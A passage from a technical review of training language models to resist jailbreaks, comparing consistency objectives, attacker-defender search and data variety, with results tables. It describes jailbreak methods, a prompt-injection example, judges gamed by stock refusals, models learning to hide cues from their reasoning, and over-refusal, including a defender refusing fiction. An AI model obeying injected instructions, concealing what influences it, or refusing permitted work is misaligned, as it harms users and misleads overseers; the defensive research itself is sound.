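Varied conversations helped even with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but attacks written by people remained much harder to resist. A version that used a separate model to score the answers brought the MHJ rate down to 29%. All these tests replayed recorded messages, so an attacker who adapted to the trained model might do better.

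Ma and colleagues' training also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 10% to 20% of harmless prompts. Miah and colleagues started from the same model, but after their training it complied fully with 94% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than before. One likely reason is that Miah and colleagues included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, some of which built up gradually to an alarming but acceptable question, while Ma and colleagues took their harmless conversations from a general collection. Harmless conversations that match the attacks in length and form may not prevent over-refusal if their topics are much safer.

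### Drawing conversation structures at random

A developer could combine these ideas by drawing each part of a training conversation separately:

1. Pick a harmful intent and a harmless one on the same topic that would use the same tools.
2. Draw the turn $k$ at which the aim becomes clear, from 1 to 6, and then draw 0 to 3 turns to follow it.
3. Draw how the aim arrives. The user might state it outright or spread it over several messages, or it might appear in the system prompt or a tool's output.
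4. Draw the length of the system prompt, from nothing to several pages. Separately, draw whether it is neutral, urges caution, encourages tool use or claims that harmful help is allowed.
5. Draw whether there are no tools, irrelevant tools or tools that could carry out the request. Vary the format of their descriptions and whether the model is told to use them.
6. Write both conversations with the same draws, check that each intent survived, and give the model a correct response to learn at each chosen turn.

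For example, an agent with a purchasing tool might discuss saws with a user for two turns before the user asks it to order one for cutting down a stop sign. In the harmless version, the user wants to cut down a dead apple tree instead. The agent should order the saw only in the harmless version, and a written refusal doesn't count if the agent places the order anyway.

The order of the draws in step 2 matters. Suppose the developer instead drew the total number of turns $n$ evenly from 1 to 6 and then placed the aim evenly among those turns. The probability that it appears at turn $j$ would be

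$$P(k=j) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{n=j}^{6}\frac{1}{n}.$$

That gives about 41% for the first turn and 3% for the sixth. Out of 5,000 harmful conversations, only about 139 would introduce the harmful aim at turn six. Drawing $k$ first gives about 833 conversations for each turn. The extra turns after the harmful aim prevent a different shortcut. If the aim always came last, a model could learn that nothing after a refusal needs careful judgement. Real users may push again after a refusal or move on to a harmless question.

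The right response also depends on who introduced the harmful aim. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent should ignore the instruction and still write the summary. Labelling the whole conversation as harmful would teach the agent to refuse an innocent user. Similarly, the opening turns of a gradual attack may deserve ordinary answers, and the model shouldn't learn to refuse them because of what comes later.

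Researchers have handled these earlier turns in different ways. Miah and colleagues made a separate training example from each turn, labelled according to the conversation up to that point. Ma and colleagues rewarded only the final turn. When they spread that reward over every turn, safety fell and the model complied more readily, probably because most early turns were harmless. Training on every turn may still work, but this result suggests that each turn needs its own label.

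The balance between harmful and harmless conversations also needs testing. When Ma and colleagues used more harmful conversations, the model resisted human-written attacks better but refused many more harmless requests. Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly, so they kept equal numbers.

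## Choosing the training objective

After creating variants of a request, a developer has to choose what training should minimise. One option is the average loss. The alternatives add a comparison between the variants. Some compare scores, while others compare whole answers or internal activations.

Let $R_c(\theta)$ be the risk in context $c$, meaning the average loss (or negative reward) over all intents put into that context, and let $m$ be the number of contexts. Let $s$ be a plain prompt, $s'$ a disguised version of it, and $\theta_0$ the model's weights before this stage of training. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the model's activation at layer $l$ and token $t$.

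| Objective | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Average loss | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_c R_c(\theta)$ |
| Variance penalty (V-REx) | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_c R_c(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_c[R_c(\theta)]$ |
| Output consistency | $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s')$, where $y$ is the original model's answer to $s$ |
| Activation consistency | $\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\,\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(s') - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(s)\rVert^2$ |

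The first two objectives require a trustworthy score for every variant, while the last two require only a model that already responds correctly to the plain prompt, because its behaviour on that prompt serves as the target.

### Why a penalty on differences can backfire

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues introduced the variance penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), for models trained on data from several domains. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective is the average risk, and as $\lambda$ grows, training concentrates on making the risks equal. They also tried a version that can give negative weight to every domain except the worst one, but found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective.

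Two risks can become equal in either direction, however. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision on 10% of requests in a multiple-choice format and on 50% of the same requests in role-play. With a penalty weight of 10, the loss is 0.7:

| Multiple-choice risk | Role-play risk | Mean | Variance | Mean + 10 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
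| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Making the model as bad at multiple choice as it is at role-play lowers the loss to 0.5, and making it almost as bad lowers it slightly further. The last row is still the best outcome, and training would move towards it if role-play were easy to improve. If role-play is stuck at 0.5, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the model worse at multiple choice.

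The slope of the loss shows when this happens. With two contexts, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the risks. If $R_1$ is the lower risk and $R_2$ the higher one,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_1} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(R_2 - R_1),$$

which is negative whenever $\lambda > 1/(R_2 - R_1)$. Here the threshold is 2.5. At a weight of 10 the slope is −1.5, so raising the multiple-choice risk by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.015. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Above the threshold, some change to the weights lowers the loss while making the better context worse, except in special cases, such as when every small weight change affects the two risks in the same proportion.

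### Anchoring the penalty to a reliable format

Safety training is prone to this failure because some variants have more reliable scores than others. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer. A free-form answer to a disguised request needs a judge model, which makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore replace the symmetric penalty with a one-sided one, which they call Anchor Invariance Regularization. They pick a checkable format $a$ as the anchor and penalise only the distance of the other contexts from it:

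$$\sum_{c \neq a}\Big(R_c(\theta) - \mathrm{sg}\big[R_a(\theta)\big]\Big)^2$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, which means the training software computes the anchor's risk as usual but treats it as a constant when computing the weight updates. In the example above, the penalty is $(0.5 - 0.1)^2 = 0.16$. Its slope is 0.8 with respect to the role-play risk and zero with respect to the multiple-choice risk, so the penalty does not directly train the multiple-choice answers. Performance on the anchor can still change because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

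The penalty also pushes down the scores of free-form answers when they score better than the anchor. Wang, Yao and colleagues intend this as a check on answers that merely please the judge. It would also penalize a model that had really become better at refusing in free text than at picking the safe option from a list.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and appeared both in checkable formats and in common jailbreak templates. At each training step, they drew prompts of both kinds for the same intent and sampled three answers to each. The difference in average reward between anchors and free-form variants set the size of the correction. The table gives safety results for two closely related reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. Every row used the same groups of prompts.

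| Training | Group accuracy, same procedure | Group accuracy, different procedure | Single-prompt accuracy, different procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% | 13.73% | 73.04% |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.40% | 8.82% | 62.25% |
| GRPO with anchored penalty | 84.62% | 60.78% | 88.24% |
| GSPO | 70.19% | 16.67% | 70.59% |
| GSPO with variance penalty | 33.20% | 12.75% | 67.16% |
| GSPO with anchored penalty | 98.08% | 63.73% | 93.14% |

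The out-of-distribution test used prompts written by different models and constructed with different procedures from the training prompts. The percentages fit a test of 102 intents, in which ordinary GRPO got every variant right for 14 intents and the anchored version for 62, a difference far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, got every variant right for 27 of the same intents (26.47%).

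The variance penalty did worse than no penalty, as the theory predicts. It did much less damage in mathematics, where a program can check most answers whatever the format, and GRPO's group accuracy on familiar variants fell only from 64.60% to 60.71%. This fits the explanation that unequal reliability causes the problem. The penalty weight is harder to reconcile with that explanation. The anchored penalty worked best at a weight of about 0.0008, and total rewards for free-form safety answers ranged from −2 to 3.75. Even with the widest gap on that scale, the weight would have to be above 0.17 to cross the theorem's threshold. The comparison is rough because the main loss uses a different scale, but unless the variance penalty had a much larger weight than the anchored penalty, something else may have contributed to its poor results.

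In a stress test, Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced the judge for free-form answers with a crude rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". Both ordinary GRPO and the anchored version earned nearly full reward under this rule. When a proper judge scored the answers, ordinary GRPO did badly, but the anchored version kept much of its safety. A developer whose judge rewards stock refusals too generously would therefore benefit from including some checkable prompts in training.

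They also measured how far the activations for different variants of an intent lay from their common centre. The average distance fell from 86.47 under ordinary GRPO to 71.54 with the anchored penalty. The distance would shrink if the model had learned to represent disguised requests more like plain ones, but also if training had made all activations smaller.

These results come from a single base model with 14 billion parameters. The second test set changed both the writing models and the procedure, so it doesn't show which change mattered. It's also unclear whether any of its disguises belonged to an unseen attack family. The main results don't include harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so some of the gain could come from refusing anything in such a template.

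### Using the model's own plain-prompt answer

Output consistency avoids the need to score every variant. The method began as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated opinion, under the name bias-augmented consistency training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to refusals as follows:

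1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark.
2. Disguise each one in several ways, for instance with role-play, with added text before or after it, or by hiding it in a long list of harmless requests.
3. Have the current model answer both the plain and the disguised versions.
4. Keep only the pairs in which it refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one.
5. Fine-tune the model for one pass to give its plain-prompt refusal in response to the disguised prompt.

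If the model refuses the plain stop-sign question by explaining that the missing sign could get somebody killed, it learns to give the same explanation when the question is part of a story. Nobody has to write new refusals, and if the developer changes the refusal policy, they can update the targets by regenerating the data. Step 4 left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

Activation consistency uses the same pairs but no answers. It trains the model's activations on the disguised prompt to match the original model's activations on the plain one. In a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain-prompt activations directly into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. This increased how often the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training on all token positions was unstable, so they matched activations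 only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If a story comes before the stop-sign question, both prompts end with the question, and training can compare activations on every word of it. If the story comes after the question, the prompts may share little more than the marker that closes the message, which weakens the method.

The table shows the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and the refusal rate on 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts that imitate the style of attacks. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

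| Model | Attack success, output consistency | Attack success, activation consistency | Harmless refused, output consistency | Harmless refused, activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 54.4% → 16.9% | 4.8% → 7.8% | 4.8% → 6.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 71.3% → 13.5% | 6.7% → 9.5% | 6.7% → 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 88.8% → 72.4% | 1.9% → 7.6% | 1.9% → 0.0% |
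| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 76.4% → 56.3% | 2.9% → 10.6% | 2.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 67.8% → 52.2% | 1.9% → 26.9% | 1.9% → 4.8% |

Output consistency stopped far more attacks than activation consistency in every model, but it also made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless prompts. On XSTest, Gemini's refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 10.5% to 22.1% with output consistency and to 18.6% with activation consistency, though that test used only 86 prompts. Irpan and colleagues chose the training run that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate validation data, and some other runs lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. Training with both objectives together gave about the same results as output consistency alone.

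None of the training pairs contained a harmless request, which probably explains much of the over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in suitable harmless examples would fix it. The method could produce those examples, because the model's helpful answer to a plain harmless question can be the target for the same question wrapped in a jailbreak template.

The evidence gives only limited support for using fresh answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, but the model refused only 12.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. For Gemma 3 4B, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time after training on an older model's refusals, compared with 33.7% after training on its own. Preference optimization on the same pairs, with the plain-prompt refusal as the preferred answer, cut attack success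 on Gemini to 3.5% but raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 36.2%. The test mixed attacks seen in training with unseen ones, so these figures don't isolate how well the refusals generalize to unseen attacks.

Later experiments don't settle which of the two consistency objectives is better. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets, including the model's attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one. Averaged over five models, matching attention gave the largest improvement on jailbreaks, and activation consistency gave nearly as much. On prefilling attacks, output consistency eliminated the extra compliance. The internal methods had almost nothing to train on there, probably because a language model reads from left to right, so words placed after the request can't change its activations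 on the request itself. Output consistency therefore covers more kinds of context, including those in which the disguise comes after the request.

### Training on answers the model writes as it learns

Output consistency fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of answers, which it can partly memorise. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write a new answer to the disguised prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training then reduces

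$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s', y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the model's own answers. Suppose the model begins its answer to a role-play prompt with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy, looking at the plain request, gives it 1%. Then $\delta_t = \ln 60 \approx 4.1$, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model instead begins with "Sorry", at 30% against the frozen copy's 90%, then $\delta_t \approx -1.1$ and "Sorry" becomes more likely. The model gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

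Han and colleagues used 100 HarmBench requests for training and another 100 for testing. Every disguise was a role-play or an invented scenario in the style of PAIR. The two methods performed almost equally against fixed attacks, which succeeded between 0% and 4.1% of the time. To distinguish the methods, they trained an attacker model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 test requests. The table shows the attacker's success rate and the defended model's scores on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

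| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Output consistency | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Output consistency | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
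| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Output consistency | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On-policy training was clearly safer in the two Qwen models. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the title understates the losses, since Qwen3 8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and Qwen3 4B lost 16 points in following instructions. Output consistency damaged gpt-oss-20b so badly that its perfect safety score means little, because a model that can hardly answer a mathematics question may also be unable to help with a crime.

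That collapse also raises doubts about the comparison. Han and colleagues trained with output consistency for five to nine passes over the data, at ten times the learning rate of the on-policy method, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass. Mixing in ordinary instructions, as the original method for reducing sycophancy did, might have protected the model's abilities. On-policy training also takes more compute, because the model writes several answers per prompt at every step and the frozen copy scores them all.

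The test shows that refusals carried over to new requests and to a determined attacker. It provides little evidence about other styles of disguise, because every disguise came from one style and the attacker model started from examples in that style.

Nobody has yet trained models with all four objectives on the same varied refusal data and tested them on the same unseen attacks and harmless prompts. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the average loss with penalties on risk, and Irpan and colleagues compared output consistency with activation consistency, but the two studies used models, attacks and scoring methods too different to rank all four objectives. A developer with many checkable variants could reasonably start from an anchored penalty. A developer whose model reliably refuses plain requests but fails on disguised ones could start from output consistency with harmless pairs added,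 and move to the on-policy version if the extra compute is acceptable.

### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They trained 108 models to misbehave, each in one of several ways, and then applied consistency training.

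The effect depended on the fault. In models trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, output consistency cut the misbehaviour by 48.5 percentage points and activation consistency cut it by 55.2. The broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow harmful data fell by about 17 points with both methods. But in models trained to be sycophantic, output consistency raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 points and activation consistency raised it by 18.8, although only the increase from activation consistency was statistically significant. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt and reinforces those that are stable. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, which often appeared even in answers to the plain prompts.

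Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain the difference by noting that Irpan's models usually behaved well on plain prompts, so their own answers made good targets. Initial training also seems to matter. Across the consistency methods Africa and Mani tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in instruction-tuned versions.

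Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 plain harmful requests. Without a filter, output consistency would teach it to answer those 10 in every disguise, including disguises in which it used to refuse them. The filter in step 4 of Irpan and colleagues' recipe prevents this by dropping the 10 requests, but the model then remains unsafe on them. Those requests need ordinary refusal examples first. The filter also needs an accurate judge, because any harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a refusal becomes a training target.

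Africa and Mani also report that harmful compliance scores on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those runs used other consistency methods, such as training on the answers a model was most confident in, so the figure is weak evidence about the two objectives compared here. It supports their advice to retest safety after consistency training.

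### Hiding a cue without ignoring it

A model can also learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. Output consistency makes this likely because it trains the model to copy its answer to the plain prompt. That answer never mentions the disguise, so the training penalises any mention of it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The models were given multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to a wrong answer. After output consistency training, they followed the training cue less often, but when a cue did change their answer, they were much less likely to mention it in their reasoning. The same happened on average with types of cue not in the training data. A control version trained on questions without cues mentioned cues about as often as before.

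Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model writes many answers to each version of a prompt, and a classifier marks each answer $T = 1$ if it shows the behaviour and $T = 0$ if it doesn't. If $p$ is the rate on the altered prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate on the plain one, each answer to the altered prompt earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

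For example, suppose a model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with a cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue receives $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that doesn't receives $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = 0.14$. Neither value depends on what the model says about the cue.

Rate matching reduced cue-following less than output consistency did on the type of cue used in training. On the other types, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching produced an average improvement in gpt-oss-20b. Rate matching largely preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, except for the training cue in gpt-oss-20b. It used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for output consistency, but it required generating 16,384 answers, 128 for each of the two versions of every question.

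Imran and colleagues didn't test refusals. For refusals, $T$ could mark whether an answer gives real help with the harm, which would leave the model free to point out that a story looks like a cover for a request. That freedom could matter to a developer who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It also matters for methods like Miah and colleagues', in which the model lists such signs before answering. On-policy consistency training wouldn't preserve it, because the frozen copy is given only the plain prompt and would assign a low probability to any comment on the disguise. However, if none of the safe answers the model writes mention the disguise, rate matching will also reward leaving it out.

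### Cues that move, and cues that are right

A direct comparison suggests that none of these objectives teaches a model to judge whether a cue deserves attention. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used output consistency, activation consistency, attention matching and rate matching to train two open models on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. All four methods made the models follow this cue less, but they worked less well on five other types of cue.

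Rate matching transferred best, but part of its apparent success in Gemma 2 2B came from a bias toward answering D that the model had developed. It answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, which made it seem to resist cues for A, B and C.

The methods' effects also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared cues in different positions that the original Llama 3.1 8B had followed about equally often. After activation consistency training, cue-following fell by 82% when the cue came before the answer options but by only 17% when it came after them. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, output consistency made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue than before. In Llama, rate matching depended least on position. Developers therefore still need varied data even with a better objective, and those who train on stories placed before the request should also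 train on stories placed after it.

To look for a cause, the researchers took a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer and reset their activations to the values they had without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had evidently reduced the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it, which may be why the cue regained its effect in a new position.

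Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on the same questions. All four objectives are minimized when the model ignores the cue, so some loss was to be expected. The equivalent for refusals would be a model that learns to disregard false claims to be a road worker and then disregards true ones too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tried to fix this by making the target for output consistency depend on whether the cue is right. This mostly made the model worse at resisting wrong cues, without making it better at telling right cues from wrong ones.

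## More variety, searched attacks or taught reasons

Whichever of these objectives a developer uses, they must also choose a limited number of training examples. Those examples could cover a wider variety of contexts, include attacks that another model finds by searching for weak points, or explain more fully why the model should refuse. Most published methods change several of these at once. A few experiments change only one and keep the rest of the training fixed, so they are the most useful guide to which examples to add.

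### Choosing examples that differ

A developer choosing 100 attack prompts could draw them at random from a large collection or pick them to be as different from each other as possible. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* compares the two methods. The researchers gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and ran them through Mistral 7B, an open model with light safety training. Prompts from different attack families often produced similar activations even when their wording had little in common. A set of prompts that looks varied to a person may therefore produce much less variety in the model's activations.

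So they measured variety in the activations. They reduced each prompt's activation to 25 numbers, $z_i$, and built the training set $S$ one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt whose nearest neighbour in the set was farthest away:

$$i_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

This rule skips near-copies of prompts already in the set. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of harmless instructions plus either the prompts selected by the rule or randomly drawn ones. The table shows how many prompts the model explicitly refused on two adversarial benchmarks of about 2,000 prompts each. The second benchmark combines several attack techniques in each prompt.

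| Attack prompts in training | WildJailbreak, chosen | WildJailbreak, random | Combined techniques, chosen | Combined techniques, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The chosen prompts did better than random ones at every sample size, but never by more than two percentage points. On WildJailbreak, 80 chosen prompts produced as many refusals as 90 random ones, a saving of about ten examples. On the other benchmark, the saving was about three. Adding examples mattered far more. Going from 50 random prompts to 100 raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 125 to 461, though that was still less than a quarter of the benchmark's prompts.

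The random draws came from the same 32 papers, so they were already varied, and the experiment compares them with a slightly more varied set. A narrow set might have done much worse. The counts also can't show whether the model recognised more harm or just became more likely to refuse. Still, selection requires running each candidate through the model only once, so it is worthwhile when people have to check every example by hand.

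### Does variety teach more than its parts?

Training on many kinds of example can help simply because one of them happens to resemble the test. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate this effect from a benefit of variety itself. They studied monitors, which are classifiers that flag unsafe-looking conversations, so their results don't directly concern models that refuse.

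The initial training set deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about tool calls. A classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training set, but an average of 38.8% across the seven excluded kinds. It caught almost none of the conversations in which a model lied about a missing or failed tool.

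They then added the excluded kinds of failure back in two ways. In one, they trained seven classifiers, each with one extra kind. In the other, they held out each kind in turn and trained one classifier on the other six together. Suppose the held-out kind is scheming. If any of the six classifiers trained with a single other kind catches a scheming conversation, the conversation's resemblance to that kind is enough to explain the catch. If only the classifier trained on all six catches it, that classifier has learned something from the combination that the others did not learn from any single kind.

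The combined classifier did much better at detecting scheming and hidden tool calls. For most other kinds of conversation, it caught about as many as the separate classifiers did between them. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Each separate classifier may wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so the six together may wrongly flag up to 6%. Counting a catch by any of them therefore makes the separate classifiers look better. The combined classifier was trained on more unsafe conversations in total, which favours it. A chat model might gain more or less from variety than a classifier, because it has to write a suitable answer as well as tell the cases apart.

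Feng and colleagues got a steadier gain by adding a detector that flags any conversation whose activations are unlike the training data. Average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.8% without any examples of the missing failures. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut that rate to 7.6%, with no loss of detection.

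### Training an attacker to find the gaps

When contexts are varied at random, many examples use contexts that the model already handles. A search can focus on the model's current failures, much as automatic domain randomization adjusted a simulator to what the robot policy could do. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack and another to defend.

The attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, receives a plain harmful request and rewrites it. Its instructions tell it to preserve the intent but contain no examples of jailbreaks, so it has to discover through reinforcement learning which disguises work. The reward for a rewrite is

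$$R = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c}{2} \times I$$

where $r$ is 1 if the target model refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ measures how well the answer serves the original request. The last three range from 0 to 1.

Multiplying by $I$ matters because the easiest way to avoid a refusal is to stop asking for anything harmful. Suppose one rewrite gets an excellent answer (0.9) but has drifted from the original question (0.1), while another scores 0.5 on both measures. Their averages are equal, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the attacker learns to keep the request harmful. This addresses the problem that Huang and colleagues found in *JailMeter*, where many apparent jailbreaks no longer answered the original request.

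The defender was Llama 3.1 8B. Its training had four steps:

1. Collect about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had got past the model.
2. Apply reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing. A refusal earns more if it gives reasons and points to something safe and useful.
3. Sample many answers to each rewrite from the resulting model and keep the best refusal. If there is none, have another model write one.
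4. Fine-tune on these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and helpful answers to ordinary instructions, in equal parts.

Step 2 alone raised refusals of the rewrites from 0% to 48%. The rate rose no further because, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answers to any one prompt were too similar to give much training signal. The model nearly always refused the plain requests and complied with the rewrites. Steps 3 and 4 turn the occasional refusals into reliable ones.

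Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on 200 harmful requests under five attacks that neither model had seen in training. In TAP, as in PAIR, another model revises the request, but TAP explores several branches of revisions at once. AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation, PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the last attack translates requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. They scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer.

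For comparison, they repeated the training with recorded PAIR attacks in place of the attacker's rewrites. The scores in the table are averages over two benchmarks of 100 requests.

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
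| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

Training on searched attacks cut the average by 43.2%, and training on PAIR attacks cut it by 28.6%. These figures understate the difference in generalization because they include PAIR, which only the second model trained on. On the four attacks that neither model trained on, the reductions were about 51% and 9%.

This is good evidence against training on a single attack family. It is weaker evidence for search, because no third model was trained on an equal number of examples from many known families, such as the tactics in WildJailbreak. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the attacker discovers basic elements that many attacks share. A mixture of existing attacks might contain the same elements, and it wouldn't require training an attacker.

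### Where the searched attacks fell short

PAIR was the hardest attack to stop, probably because it revises its prompt after each refusal. Its score fell by 28% on one benchmark and 20% on the other. On the second, the defender refused 11% of the time, no more often than the original model, so the whole improvement came from vaguer and less convincing answers. When Markasserithodi and colleagues instead replayed a standard set of recorded PAIR prompts, none succeeded, so a developer who tested only with recorded attacks would have missed the weakness.

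On one of the two benchmarks, translated requests became more successful, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. The model trained on PAIR attacks got worse by a similar amount, so the cause is probably something the two training runs shared. Neither run had any reported examples in those languages. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the harm negligible because 0.115 is low, but that average includes refusals. The defender refused 77% of these requests, down from 92%, and the answers it did give averaged about 0.5.

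Training also made the model less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but these came from the same collection as its harmless training examples. On XSTest, it answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts:

| Type of harmless prompt | Answered |
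|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

The attacker had learned to use fiction and role-play, and the defender learned to refuse them. Markasserithodi and colleagues admit that the defender "classifies by framing features rather than user intent", but argue that refusing such prompts is a reasonable tradeoff for stopping common jailbreaks. The tradeoff is a bad one for novelists, and classifying by framing means that some of the 43.2% comes from recognising $c$ instead of $z$. In the WildJailbreak experiment, training on harmless requests in adversarial form prevented most of this kind of over-refusal. The harmless examples in the CHASE training set were all ordinary instructions, so the obvious next test is to have the attacker rewrite harmless requests too.

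Two more rounds of attack and defence raised the average reduction to 66.1% and then 76.0%. PAIR's scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, but translated requests on the same benchmark still worked better than they had before training. The attacker got past the hardened defender more often in each round, but the answers it obtained became much less convincing. Repeating the search clearly helps against these attacks. However, Markasserithodi and colleagues report helpfulness tests only for the first round, so the later rounds' effect on helpfulness is unknown.

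### Teaching the model to use what it knows

Searching for new attacks is most useful if the model can't detect that the disguised requests are harmful. If it can detect the harm but complies anyway, training on better answers to existing prompts may help more. Wang, Qin and colleagues' repeated-sampling test suggests the second case, because models that complied with a disguised request often refused it in at least one of 128 attempts. The defender's training in *CHASE* also makes use of occasional refusals, by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

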